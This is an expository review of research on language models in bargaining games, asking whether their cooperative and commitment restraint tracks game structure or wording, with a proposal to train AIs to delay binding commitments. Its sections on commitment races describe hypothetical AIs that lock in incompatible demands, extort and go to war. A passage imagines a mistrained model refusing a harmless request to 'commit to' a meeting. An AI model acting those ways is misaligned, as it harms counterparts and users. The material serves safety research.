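# Sensitivity of language models' bargaining restraint to labels, stories and wording

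## Bargaining games, binding commitments and the idea of training AI systems to hold back

A bargaining game is a simplified model of a situation where two sides can both gain from an agreement but want different terms. Economists and political scientists use these games to study wage talks, treaties and threats of war. Researchers now give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to see how the models treat another party. The models often hold back by cooperating where a selfish player would not, offering more than they need to, or declining to lock in a demand.

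It is less clear what this restraint responds to. It may respond to the strategic structure of the game, which consists of the moves available to each player, their order, what each player knows, the payoffs, and whether a player can undo a move. Or it may respond to surface framing, meaning everything in a prompt that can change while the structure stays the same, such as the names of the options, the story, the language and the tone. The difference matters for a proposal to train AI systems to hold off from irreversible commitments, because a habit that depends on the wording of the training exercises may vanish when the wording changes.

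### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they cannot make a binding agreement. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true for B. If both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters, not their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) contains two stories that fit this game. In one, two prisoners in separate cells decide whether to confess.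 In the other, Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other would prefer, and each decides whether to hand it over. The stories are payoff-equivalent because they have the same choices and the same ranking of outcomes.

Chicken has two drivers heading straight at each other.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

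Here a driver does best to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't. This gives two equilibria in which one driver yields, and the payoffs don't settle which driver that should be. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight at random one time in ten, so they crash on average once in a hundred meetings.

In the ultimatum game, A proposes a division of 100, and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, both get nothing. The table shows two of A's possible offers.

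| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers 50** | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **A offers 1** | 99, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B cares only about money, B will accept an offer of 1, and if A foresees this, A will offer no more than that. A may therefore offer close to 50 out of generosity, or because A expects B to reject an insultingly low offer.

In the demand game, both sides claim a share of 100 at the same time instead of taking turns. Each side receives what it claimed if the claims total 100 or less, and both receive nothing if they total more.

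| | B claims 40 | B claims 50 | B claims 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A claims 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A claims 50** | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **A claims 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, whether the split is 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to claim everything and get nothing, because neither can gain by lowering its claim alone. As in Chicken, the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and each side has a motive to settle the outcome in its own favour.

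### Binding commitments and cheap talk

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first edition 1960) shows how a bargainer can make a commitment binding. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who announces a limit of $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, the announcement is cheap talk, a message that is free to send and binds nobody. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable, irrevocable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now really $16,000, and the seller can accept that price or lose the sale.

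The bet is a binding commitment, a move that removes or heavily penalises one's own later options so that the other side can rely on it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates "soft" devices, which penalise an option, as the bet does, from "hard" devices, which delete the option altogether, as when a general burns the boats. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, writes that the other side must be able to observe either kind of commitment, and that the side making it must be unable to reverse it. A reversible commitment leaves the game unchanged. The house buyer's bet is less irreversible than it looks because, as Schelling points out, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

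When a commitment is binding, the player who makes it first has the advantage. Suppose A throws the steering wheel out of the car while B is watching. B now chooses between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and swerves. In the demand game, suppose A locks in a claim of 60 and B sees it. B can claim 40 or get nothing. A could even have locked in 99, because the commitment in effect turns the demand game into an ultimatum game with A as the proposer.

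How large a demand a player should commit to depends on what comes afterwards. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, analysed a demand game in which incompatible commitments destroy the surplus. In a single round, players who commit in equilibrium always demand the whole surplus. When the game repeats and past agreements shape the status quo for later rounds, there are equilibria in which patient players commit to fair demands almost all the time, provided that committing lowers their payoff only slightly. A player who understands the structure should therefore behave quite differently in the two cases, even if both are described in the same words.

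The wording of a promise also doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents could make non-binding deals to help one another, or they could sign contracts. A program enforced some of the contracts. Others were written in ordinary language, and a separate model decided what they required. A promise to pay a partner later might read much the same in each setting, but it is binding only when it is enforced.

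Binding commitments can support cooperation as well as coercion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the discarded steering wheel as an instrument of coercion, but also describes how an assistant's ability to commit could help people cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this ability dual-use because an AI system that can credibly promise to erase private information is easier to trust, but the same credibility would also help it extort others.

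### The commitment race

If the first side to commit to a demand wins, each side wants to commit before the other. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) called this a commitment race and described the risk that both sides lock in incompatible demands. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a threat came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects the victim to give way, and gives way itself when it meets a credible threat. Being first depends less on timing than on knowledge, since a commitment only influences those who learn of it while they can still adapt.

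The harm comes from rushing to commit. Both agents would do better if they learned more about the world and each other first, but each can gain individually by committing while it still knows little. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two artificial general intelligences that each decide early on to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war because each believes it is defending fairness.

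People often threaten each other but seldom end up in ruinous fights. Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might not manage as well, because a person can hardly make an unbreakable lifelong vow on a whim, whereas an AI system might only have to alter its own code. Reputation, which restrains human bullies, may also matter less when the stakes are very high. This argument is about a certain kind of agent and is not based on observations of real ones. Kokotajlo described the claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and was not certain the problem is a big one.

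The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, gives a shorter example in an April 2026 agenda. Two AIs are competing for a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but the other can verify this only after a delay. During that delay they may both act, and their successors' demands then add up to 120% of the resource.

Some added assumptions show why a sensible agent might take the gamble. Suppose the resource is worth 100, two AIs that both wait split it evenly, an AI that sees a locked demand of 60 settles for 40, and a clash leaves both with nothing.

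| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is again a game of Chicken. If A thinks that B will lock in with probability *p*, A earns 60(1 − *p*) on average by locking in and 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* by waiting. Locking in is better when *p* is below one fifth. An AI that thinks the other has a 10% chance of locking in therefore expects 54 from locking in and 49 from waiting. If both AIs make that estimate, both lock in and both get nothing. If war meant a loss of 100 for each side instead of zero, the threshold would fall, but only to one in fifteen.

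The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that conditional commitments, such as demanding 60 unless the other side turns out to have locked in an incompatible demand, are enough to prevent clashes. An AI may reason that a counterpart who sees the escape clause will exploit it by demanding more, and so keep its own commitment unconditional. Schelling described a similar problem for bargainers who write to each other by post. A commitment binds on signature, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may have signed before either letter is delivered.

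### Training systems to wait

One response is to train early AI systems to delay binding commitments until they have deliberated. Early systems matter because their commitments may bind later systems. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, describes a strategy like this, in which an agent makes certain partial commitments early but delays the full one until it has learned or thought more. Training would make this patience a lasting disposition.

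Thinking longer before making commitments could help agents find safe Pareto improvements, which interest the Center on Long-Term Risk. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every side better off, whatever its original strategy was. For example, two AIs might agree to keep their demands unchanged but, if talks fail, to accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A crude, hasty commitment can rule out such an agreement.

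The environment can also impose a delay. In one design, every commitment on a shared registry stays tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent that made it may withdraw it. An agent that published later may make its final decision depend on the decision of an agent that published earlier. In Chicken, when both drivers have committed to going straight, the one who committed second can therefore withdraw if the first does not.

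An AI can also lose by waiting. In the table above, an AI that always waits, and whose rival can count on it, ends up with 40 instead of 50. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. Two parties who don't know which of them will end up rich may both agree to share, but once they know, the richer one has no reason to sign. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that interventions might "excessively delay" useful commitments, which is one reason its planned evaluations look for narrow failures of reasoning rather than broad bargaining habits. Training a system to be reluctant to commit in every case would therefore be a mistake. It has to understand the structure of a situation well enough to distinguish cases where a move is irreversible and the other side's move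 is still unseen from cases where commitment is harmless or urgent.

### What a model might learn from stylised games

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a narrower set of tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods adjust the parameters until the model gives the right answers on the training tasks, without writing an instruction such as "think before you commit" into it. Many different internal processes could produce the same answers.

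The training tasks would probably be small, artificial games, because a program can generate any number of short games with known payoffs and score them automatically. Nobody can put a model through even one real negotiation between powerful AI systems over a contested resource. Researchers already use such games to study ordinary bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), for instance, uses a structured haggling game between a buyer and a seller both to train models and to compare them, with 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) warns that developers can fine-tune on situations that are easy to present, but the behaviour would have to carry over to strange future ones, and training may produce only a "shallow" fix that covers the cases they can test.

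Training a model to hold back could teach it to respond to the wording of the games rather than their structure. Suppose that every training game with an irreversible option labels that option "Commit" and the alternative "Wait". A model might learn to hold off when a move is irreversible and the other side's move is still unseen, or it might learn to avoid whatever is labelled "Commit". Both habits would earn full marks in training, so the scores would not favour the one the developers wanted. Outside these games, a model that had learned to avoid the label might send out a subagent with instructions nobody can amend, which is a binding commitment, because the word "commit" did not appear in its prompt. It might also refuse when a user asks it to "commit to" a Tuesday meeting that it could cancel with one message.

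Bargaining practice changes how models talk. When researchers trained small models on negotiation tasks in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), phrases such as "firm" and "final offer" rose from 1% to 11% of messages in CaSiNo, a game about sharing out camping supplies, and from 3% to 23% in haggling over Craigslist goods. The trained models also behaved differently, making more active use of rejection. But a "final offer" is not binding unless something enforces it, and these percentages do not measure how a model would treat a move it could not take back.

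### Two kinds of restraint

"Restraint" has two meanings here. Cooperative restraint means forgoing a move that would gain at the other side's expense, as when a player cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma or offers 50 in the ultimatum game when 1 might be accepted. Commitment restraint means holding off from a binding, irreversible commitment until there has been time to deliberate. A player can have either without the other. An AI that asks for 60 but keeps the demand open to revision while it studies its counterpart shows commitment restraint but little cooperative restraint. The two AIs that went to war over rival definitions of fairness showed cooperative restraint without commitment restraint, since each wanted no more than what it considered a fair share but committed to its definition too early.

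The proposal to train AI systems to wait is about commitment restraint, which is the kind relevant to commitment races. Most experiments with language models instead measure cooperative restraint, by counting cooperative choices or recording the size of offers. Only a few give a model the option of making a binding move and record whether and when it does so.

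## When a change of wording should change a choice

If two prompts describe the same strategic structure, a player who responds only to that structure will play both the same way. But some changes that look like mere wording alter the game, and sometimes a sensible player should pay attention to a name.

### Changes that leave the game the same

We can change a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by renaming cooperating "J" and defecting "F", listing F first, then doubling every payoff and adding one.

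| | B plays F | B plays J |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays F** | 3, 3 | 11, 1 |
| **A plays J** | 1, 11 | 7, 7 |

Player A still earns more from F than from J whatever B does (3 instead of 1, or 11 instead of 7), and both players still prefer 7 each to 3 each. Anyone who knows that J means "cooperate" can recover the original table. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines payoff equivalence through this kind of one-to-one relabelling, in which every combination of moves keeps its payoffs.

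Doubling and adding one is a positive affine rescaling, which multiplies every number by the same positive amount and then adds a constant. If the numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player values each outcome, including under uncertainty, this rescaling doesn't change the player's choice. A player picks the option with the higher average utility, and the average of 2*x* + 1 is twice the average of *x*, plus one, so the same option still has the higher average. A and B can even use different scales, because neither player's choice depends on comparing A's numbers with B's.

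A change of wording can change the best choice even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. In Chicken, with a crash worth −10, a driver should go straight only if the chance that the other will do so is below one in ten. If a crash is worth −100, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but the threshold drops to one in a hundred. A model that swerves more often after this change is responding to the game's structure.

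In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) showed models each prisoner's-dilemma story twice, swapping which of the letters A and B meant cooperation. This stops a bias toward one letter from distorting the average cooperation rate, but the average also hides the bias. A model that always answered "A" would cooperate exactly half the time and look moderately cooperative.

### Points and money are not utilities

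An experimenter can state payoffs in points or dollars in a prompt, but can't set the utility a player gets from them. Suppose player A would give up to $3 to avoid exploiting a partner who cooperates. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, defecting against a cooperator gains only $2, so A cooperates. If the payoffs are multiplied by a thousand, defecting gains $2,000, so A defects. A's values are the same in both cases, but the extra money now outweighs A's concern for the partner, so a change of stakes can be a real change in the game.

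People sometimes react to stakes in this direction. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that contestants on the game show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake. The study was observational, so games with large and small pots may have differed in other ways.

When a story doesn't give payoffs as numbers, it is less clear how a reader will value the outcomes. In one of Robinson and Burden's stories, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms, with outcomes such as moderate success or a short-lived boost to reputation. The experimenters intended these outcomes to rank like 5, 3, 1 and 0, but a reader could rank them differently. The two sides are also allies in some stories and enemies in others. Someone who cares more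 about an ally's fortunes has different utilities in the two cases, so cooperating more with the ally need not be a mistake.

### Labels as focal points

Suppose two people who can't communicate win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. The prize is the same for heads and tails, so players who ignored the names would match only half the time. Most people say "heads", expect others to say it too, and win. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out enough from the others for each player to expect the other to choose it.

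The same thing can happen in bargaining. If an experimenter calls one driver in Chicken "Main Road" and the other "Side Road", the payoffs don't settle who should yield, but both drivers may expect Side Road to do so. If they do, each does best by acting on that expectation. In the demand game, the title "Equal Split Game" could make 50 and 50 stand out from the other pairs of claims that add up to 100. For this to work, both sides have to see the label and expect each other to use it.

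The prisoner's dilemma seems to leave no room for this, since it has only one equilibrium. But that is true of the money, and the players may care about more than money. Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, analyse players who care about a partner's earnings only when they are not earning less than the partner. For illustration, suppose each player then values the partner's payoff as much as their own. The utilities become:

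| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to cooperation and defecting is the best reply to defection. A should cooperate if the chance that B cooperates is above two thirds. If a friendly name for the game raises A's estimate of that chance from 60% to 70%, A should switch from defecting to cooperating, although A is no kinder than before.

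### The "Wall Street Game" and the "Community Game"

The best-known human evidence on labels comes from Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004). Like the other human experiments described here, it concerns cooperative restraint. In their first study, 48 male college students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which was called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. Average cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to the literature survey in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023).

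In a second study, 40 Israeli pilot trainees played a game called either the "Bursa Game" (after the stock exchange) or the "Kommuna Game". The trainees cooperated more in the Kommuna Game and also expected more cooperation from one another. Their flight instructors, who did not play, expected no difference. In a third study, students who only made predictions also failed to foresee the large effect. Asking a model how a label would affect its play may therefore be a poor substitute for having it play.

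These results don't show why the names mattered. The names could have changed what players wanted or what they expected others to do. Repeating the game makes it harder to tell, because even a selfish player may cooperate in an early round to encourage cooperation later.

Ellingsen and colleagues therefore ran single-round games for real money with Swedish economics students. The possible earnings were 80, 50, 20 and 5 kronor, which are the payoffs of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game multiplied by 15, plus 5. The options were labelled "A" and "B", and only the name of the game differed. In the first experiment, with 448 decision-makers, 26.4% cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9% in the "Community Game".

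Other students in the same experiment faced a partner who knew nothing about the game. A computer chose for the partner, cooperating as often as real players had when the game had the same name. The students' cooperation rate was 26.8% in the Stock Market Game and 28.7% in the Community Game, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the word "Community" simply made people more generous, it should have raised cooperation here too, since the partner still received the money.

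Perhaps the students wanted to look good to a partner who knew about the game and their decision. In a second experiment, with 137 decision-makers, the partner saw both but still had no choice to make. The name again had no significant effect.

In the third experiment, which had 272 students, one player moved before the other. The second mover chose in advance how to respond to cooperation and to defection, and so did not have to guess what the first mover would do. The label made no significant difference to either mover's choices. This is the strongest evidence that the label's earlier effect came through expectations, because a greater desire to cooperate should also have changed the second mover's responses.

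The computer treatment still needs explaining, because the partner's cooperation rate was meant to match that of real players, and a student who cared only about what the partner would do should have behaved as before. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that people are generous towards partners they believe to be well-meaning, and a computer's choice doesn't show whether the partner means well. In their model, a player who values a well-meaning partner's money as much as their own finds cooperating worthwhile when more than half of the population is well-meaning. If a computer chooses for the partner, that share has to exceed four fifths.

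This comparison calls for caution because the simultaneous games took place in 2006 and 2007 and the sequential ones in 2009, and the financial crisis in between may have changed how students reacted to the words "Stock Market". No single experiment compared the two versions. But Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, tested labels in dictator games, where one player divides the money and the other has no move to predict. The labels had no clear effect there either, which fits the explanation based on expectations.

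*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* surveys studies in which the measured effect of a label ranges from the 34.6 points above to 8.9 points in the opposite direction. The paper also describes a new experiment with 188 participants in Zürich. Groups of four decided how much of 20 points to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The game's name had no significant effect on what people gave in a single round. Over ten rounds, average contributions were 11.19 points in the "Community Game" and 7.44 in the "Wall Street Game".

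Most of that gap came from people whom an earlier test had classed as prosocial. Their contributions fell from 76% to 67% of their points in the Community Game, and from 49% to 29% in the Wall Street Game. Expectations also differed between the two games, so what people want and what they expect both seem to matter once a game repeats.

A label doesn't have a fixed effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more in the "Wall Street" game than in the "Community" game, but the difference disappeared after the analysis accounted for what players expected of each other.

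A language model that cooperates more in the "Community Game" may therefore understand the payoffs but expect a more cooperative partner. An experimenter can check by fixing the partner's move, or by telling the model how likely each move is. If the name still changes the model's choice, expectations about the partner's move can't explain the change. A human-like pattern also doesn't show that the model has human-like reasons, because models learn from text written by people and may reproduce the pattern without forming any view of their partner.

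Expectations matter for commitment restraint too. In the earlier example, where two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60 out of 100, locking in is better only if the chance that the rival locks in is below 20%. If a story gives an AI good reason to raise its estimate of that chance from 10% to 30%, the AI should switch from locking in to waiting.

### Two measures

Surface sensitivity is the difference in how often a model makes a particular choice when two prompts are worded differently but have equivalent payoffs. Structural response is the difference when the structure changes but the labels and story stay the same. Suppose a model waits in 80% of runs when a prompt calls the other side a "partner" and in 50% when it says "rival", with the same rules and payoffs. Its surface sensitivity is 30 percentage points. If the model waits in 80% of runs when its demand is binding and in 20% when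 it can withdraw the demand, with the same labels, its structural response is 60 points.

Low surface sensitivity doesn't show that a model understands a game. A model that always waits has a surface sensitivity of zero, and so does one that picks at random. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues note that a model may be consistent because it ignores the game. A large structural response isn't enough either, since a model that distinguishes binding from revocable demands in a story about diplomats may fail to do so in a story about traders. The response can also be in the wrong direction, as when a model rushes into a demand because the demand is irreversible.

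Surface sensitivity is measured by comparing wordings, and neither has to be the "true" version of the game. Ockenfels and Schier (2020) conclude in *Games as frames* that no game description is neutral. But testing many wordings makes chance differences more likely. With 100 runs per prompt and a choice rate near 50%, the difference between two equivalent prompts has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The largest gap among a dozen wordings can be large even if wording has no effect on the model's choices.

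### A four-cell test of commitment restraint

In an invented example, two AIs are dividing 100 units. The model can demand 60 now, or give up 1 unit to wait and see what its rival does. The prompt gives the chance that the rival has already locked in 60 as one in three, so the model has no reason to change that estimate because of the label.

In the binding version, the model can't withdraw its demand. If it makes the demand, it gets 60 when the rival has not locked in and nothing when the rival has, for an average of 40. If it waits, it gets an even split in the first case and 40 in the second, for an average of 45.7 after the fee, so it should wait.

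In the revocable version, it should file now, because it can withdraw for free once it sees the rival's position. It ends up with the same split as if it had waited, but saves the fee.

Within each version, filing is now labelled "Commit" in half the prompts and "Circle" in the other half, while waiting is always labelled "Square". The table shows how often four imaginary models would wait.

| Model | "Commit", binding | "Commit", revocable | "Circle", binding | "Circle", revocable |
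|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Follows the structure | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Nearly always waits | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Needs both word and structure | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model that follows the word has a surface sensitivity of 80 points and no structural response, and these values are swapped for the model that follows the structure. But all four models wait 90% of the time when the option is called "Commit" and is binding, so testing only that case wouldn't distinguish them.

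Adding the revocable "Circle" case would identify only the model that nearly always waits. The other three would go from 90% to 10%, and because the word and the rule changed together, any of them could appear to understand irreversibility. The informative cases are the binding "Circle" and the revocable "Commit", where the word doesn't match the rule. A token-swap test applies the same idea to a fine-tuned model by swapping the words for its options after training.

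Results need to be reported cell by cell, because averages can hide differences in how models behave. The model that needs both word and structure has an average surface sensitivity and an average structural response of 40 points each. A model that waited in 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% of runs, reading across the table, would have the same averages. But the first model files a binding "Circle" in 90% of runs, and the second in only 50%.

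The rule also has to be put into words, and a model might learn to react to "cannot withdraw" just as it might react to "Commit". One remedy is to state the rule as a withdrawal fee of 0 units in one prompt and 1,000 in the other, so that the two prompts differ only in that number.

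## Experiments that keep the payoffs and change the labels, story, language or stakes

Few experiments on language models fill all four cells of such a test. Most keep the payoffs fixed and change the wording, which measures surface sensitivity. A few also change the game. All results below concern cooperative restraint, not commitment restraint.

### Four games and five stories

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) varied both the game and the story in tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, all now several generations old. The four games assign the same numbers, 10, 5, 3 and 2, to different outcomes. The table gives a player's own points.

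| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Snowdrift is another name for Chicken. In prisoner's delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

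Lorè and Heydari paired each game with five stories. The players were delegates from two countries, heads of two firms, industry leaders choosing an environmental policy, colleagues competing for promotion, or friends choosing a code of conduct. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times. The temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, was 0.8, so the same prompt could produce different choices.

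GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in prisoner's delight, where defecting always earns fewer points than cooperating. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and prisoner's delight and mostly defected in the other two games. The exception was the story about friends, where it cooperated in all four. LLaMA-2 gave more mixed answers. In three of the stories, its cooperation rate differed from game to game and was highest in prisoner's delight and lowest in the prisoner's dilemma.

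Lorè and Heydari also estimated how much the game and the story each helped to predict a choice. On average, a story mattered about three times as much as a game for GPT-3.5, and the reverse was true for GPT-4. For LLaMA-2, games mattered only slightly more. But GPT-3.5 didn't respond much to either. Its importance scores add up to about 0.05, compared with 0.46 for LLaMA-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction.

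It is hard to say whether GPT-4 made a mistake in the story about friends. The goal in the prompt for the heads of firms is the largest profit, while the goal in the prompt for the friends is whatever is best for the friendship, so the goal changes along with the story. But the friends' prompt defines the points as a measure of this benefit, and by that measure GPT-4 should have defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary concern for the friend's score wouldn't explain its choice to cooperate either, because a player who defects against a cooperating friend gains 5 points, while the friend loses only 3.

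The options were always called "C" and "D", the textbook abbreviations for cooperate and defect, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of labels. Running a single text 300 times measures precisely how a model responds to that text, but not how it responds to stories about friends in general. *Same Game, Different Story* by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also compares framings, but it relies on reconstructions of published cooperation rates instead of new runs, so it is not an independent test of any model.

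### Who the other player is

To avoid relying on one text per setting, Robinson and Burden had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 stories for each combination of ten topics, a real or imaginary world, and three relationships between the players. Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made a single decision in each story.

GPT-4o and Llama cooperated most with allies and least with enemies. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of cases with allies, 61% with neutral acquaintances and 44% with enemies, while Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. The topic had an even larger effect on Llama, which cooperated in 26% of stories about sport and 75% of those about global politics in the 21st century.

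Some large effects don't show up in the averages. GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of stories overall, whether they were set in the real world or an imaginary one. But in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. Opposite shifts in other stories must have cancelled this out.

The models often wrote that they were facing a prisoner's dilemma, and their choices varied just as much in those cases. Failure to recognise the game therefore doesn't fully explain the variation. However, the stories give no numbers, so the models may have valued the outcomes differently from one story to the next.

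Swapping the letters that stood for cooperating and defecting reversed 15% of decisions for Llama and Claude, and 21% for GPT-4o. Some of these reversals may be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But cooperation usually fell when it was option B, and for GPT-4o it fell by more than 30 percentage points in five settings. Option A always came first, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option.

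Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, compared neutral versions of two repeated games with versions set in three moral stories. In one story, business partners have signed a contract that obliges them to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, rival AI companies can gain users by training on private data. In the third, rival manufacturers choose between a safe cleaning product and a cheaper, polluting one.

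The games were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected. Backmann and colleagues ran each setting with five random seeds and set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove most of the randomness. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged with the share of money contributed in the public goods game.

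| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | +48.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | +43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | +28.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 20.1 | 46.9 | +26.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | +21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | +17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.7 | 15.3 | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 | +12.3 |
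| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.0 | 7.9 | +7.9 |

Every model cooperated more in the moral stories. This isn't necessarily an error, because the stories add reasons to cooperate that the neutral version lacks, such as avoiding a broken contract or a polluted river. The changes show how far these reasons outweighed each model's own earnings in its choices.

More surprisingly, most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. If they were responding to harm to outsiders, the contract story should have had the weakest effect, because a false report hurts only the partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the players' relationship may explain this, since they are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. That would fit the effect of friends on GPT-4 and of allies on GPT-4o. But the contract story is also the only one in which the players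 have made each other an explicit promise, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the promise from that of the relationship.

The models also differed in how much the story mattered compared with the structure. In an analysis of what best predicted cooperation, the three stories accounted for 57% of the total importance for GPT-4o but only 21% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude, the opponent's behaviour accounted for 37% and the choice of game for 28%.

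### Paraphrases, cheerful wording and hunger

Backmann and colleagues also checked whether wording mattered when the story stayed the same. They wrote three paraphrases of each of two settings and ran them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The cooperation score changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points, far less than the 48 points by which the moral stories changed GPT-4o's score, though two settings are a small sample.

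Changes of tone can have larger effects. In *Words Matter*, Kořínek and Štekerová (2026) had Mistral, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs but neutral wording, positive wording, or wording about hunger. Positive wording raised cooperation by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the hunger wording raised it by as much as 80. The wording had a statistically significant effect in 13 of the 16 pairings of models. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were highly sensitive to it, while Llama 3.2 barely responded.

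The 80-point figure is the largest of many comparisons, and repetition can magnify a small initial change. If two players each copy the other's previous move, they cooperate in all 25 rounds when both start by cooperating and in none when both start by defecting. A prompt that changed only their opening moves would then change the cooperation rate by 100 points.

Hunger may also change what a player thinks is at stake, as a threat to survival does in the experiment by Backmann and colleagues. In half of their settings, the simulation ended early if the model's earnings fell below a threshold. This rule changed the game's structure by giving low earnings a further consequence, and all nine models cooperated less under it. In another experiment, mentioning hunger raised cooperation. The two results don't conflict, because the models and opponents were different, but they show that a survival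 theme doesn't always change cooperation in the same direction.

### The same game in larger and smaller numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same factor changes the stakes without changing the story or wording. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10 and prompts in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games per setting. Cooperation varied with both the scale and the language.

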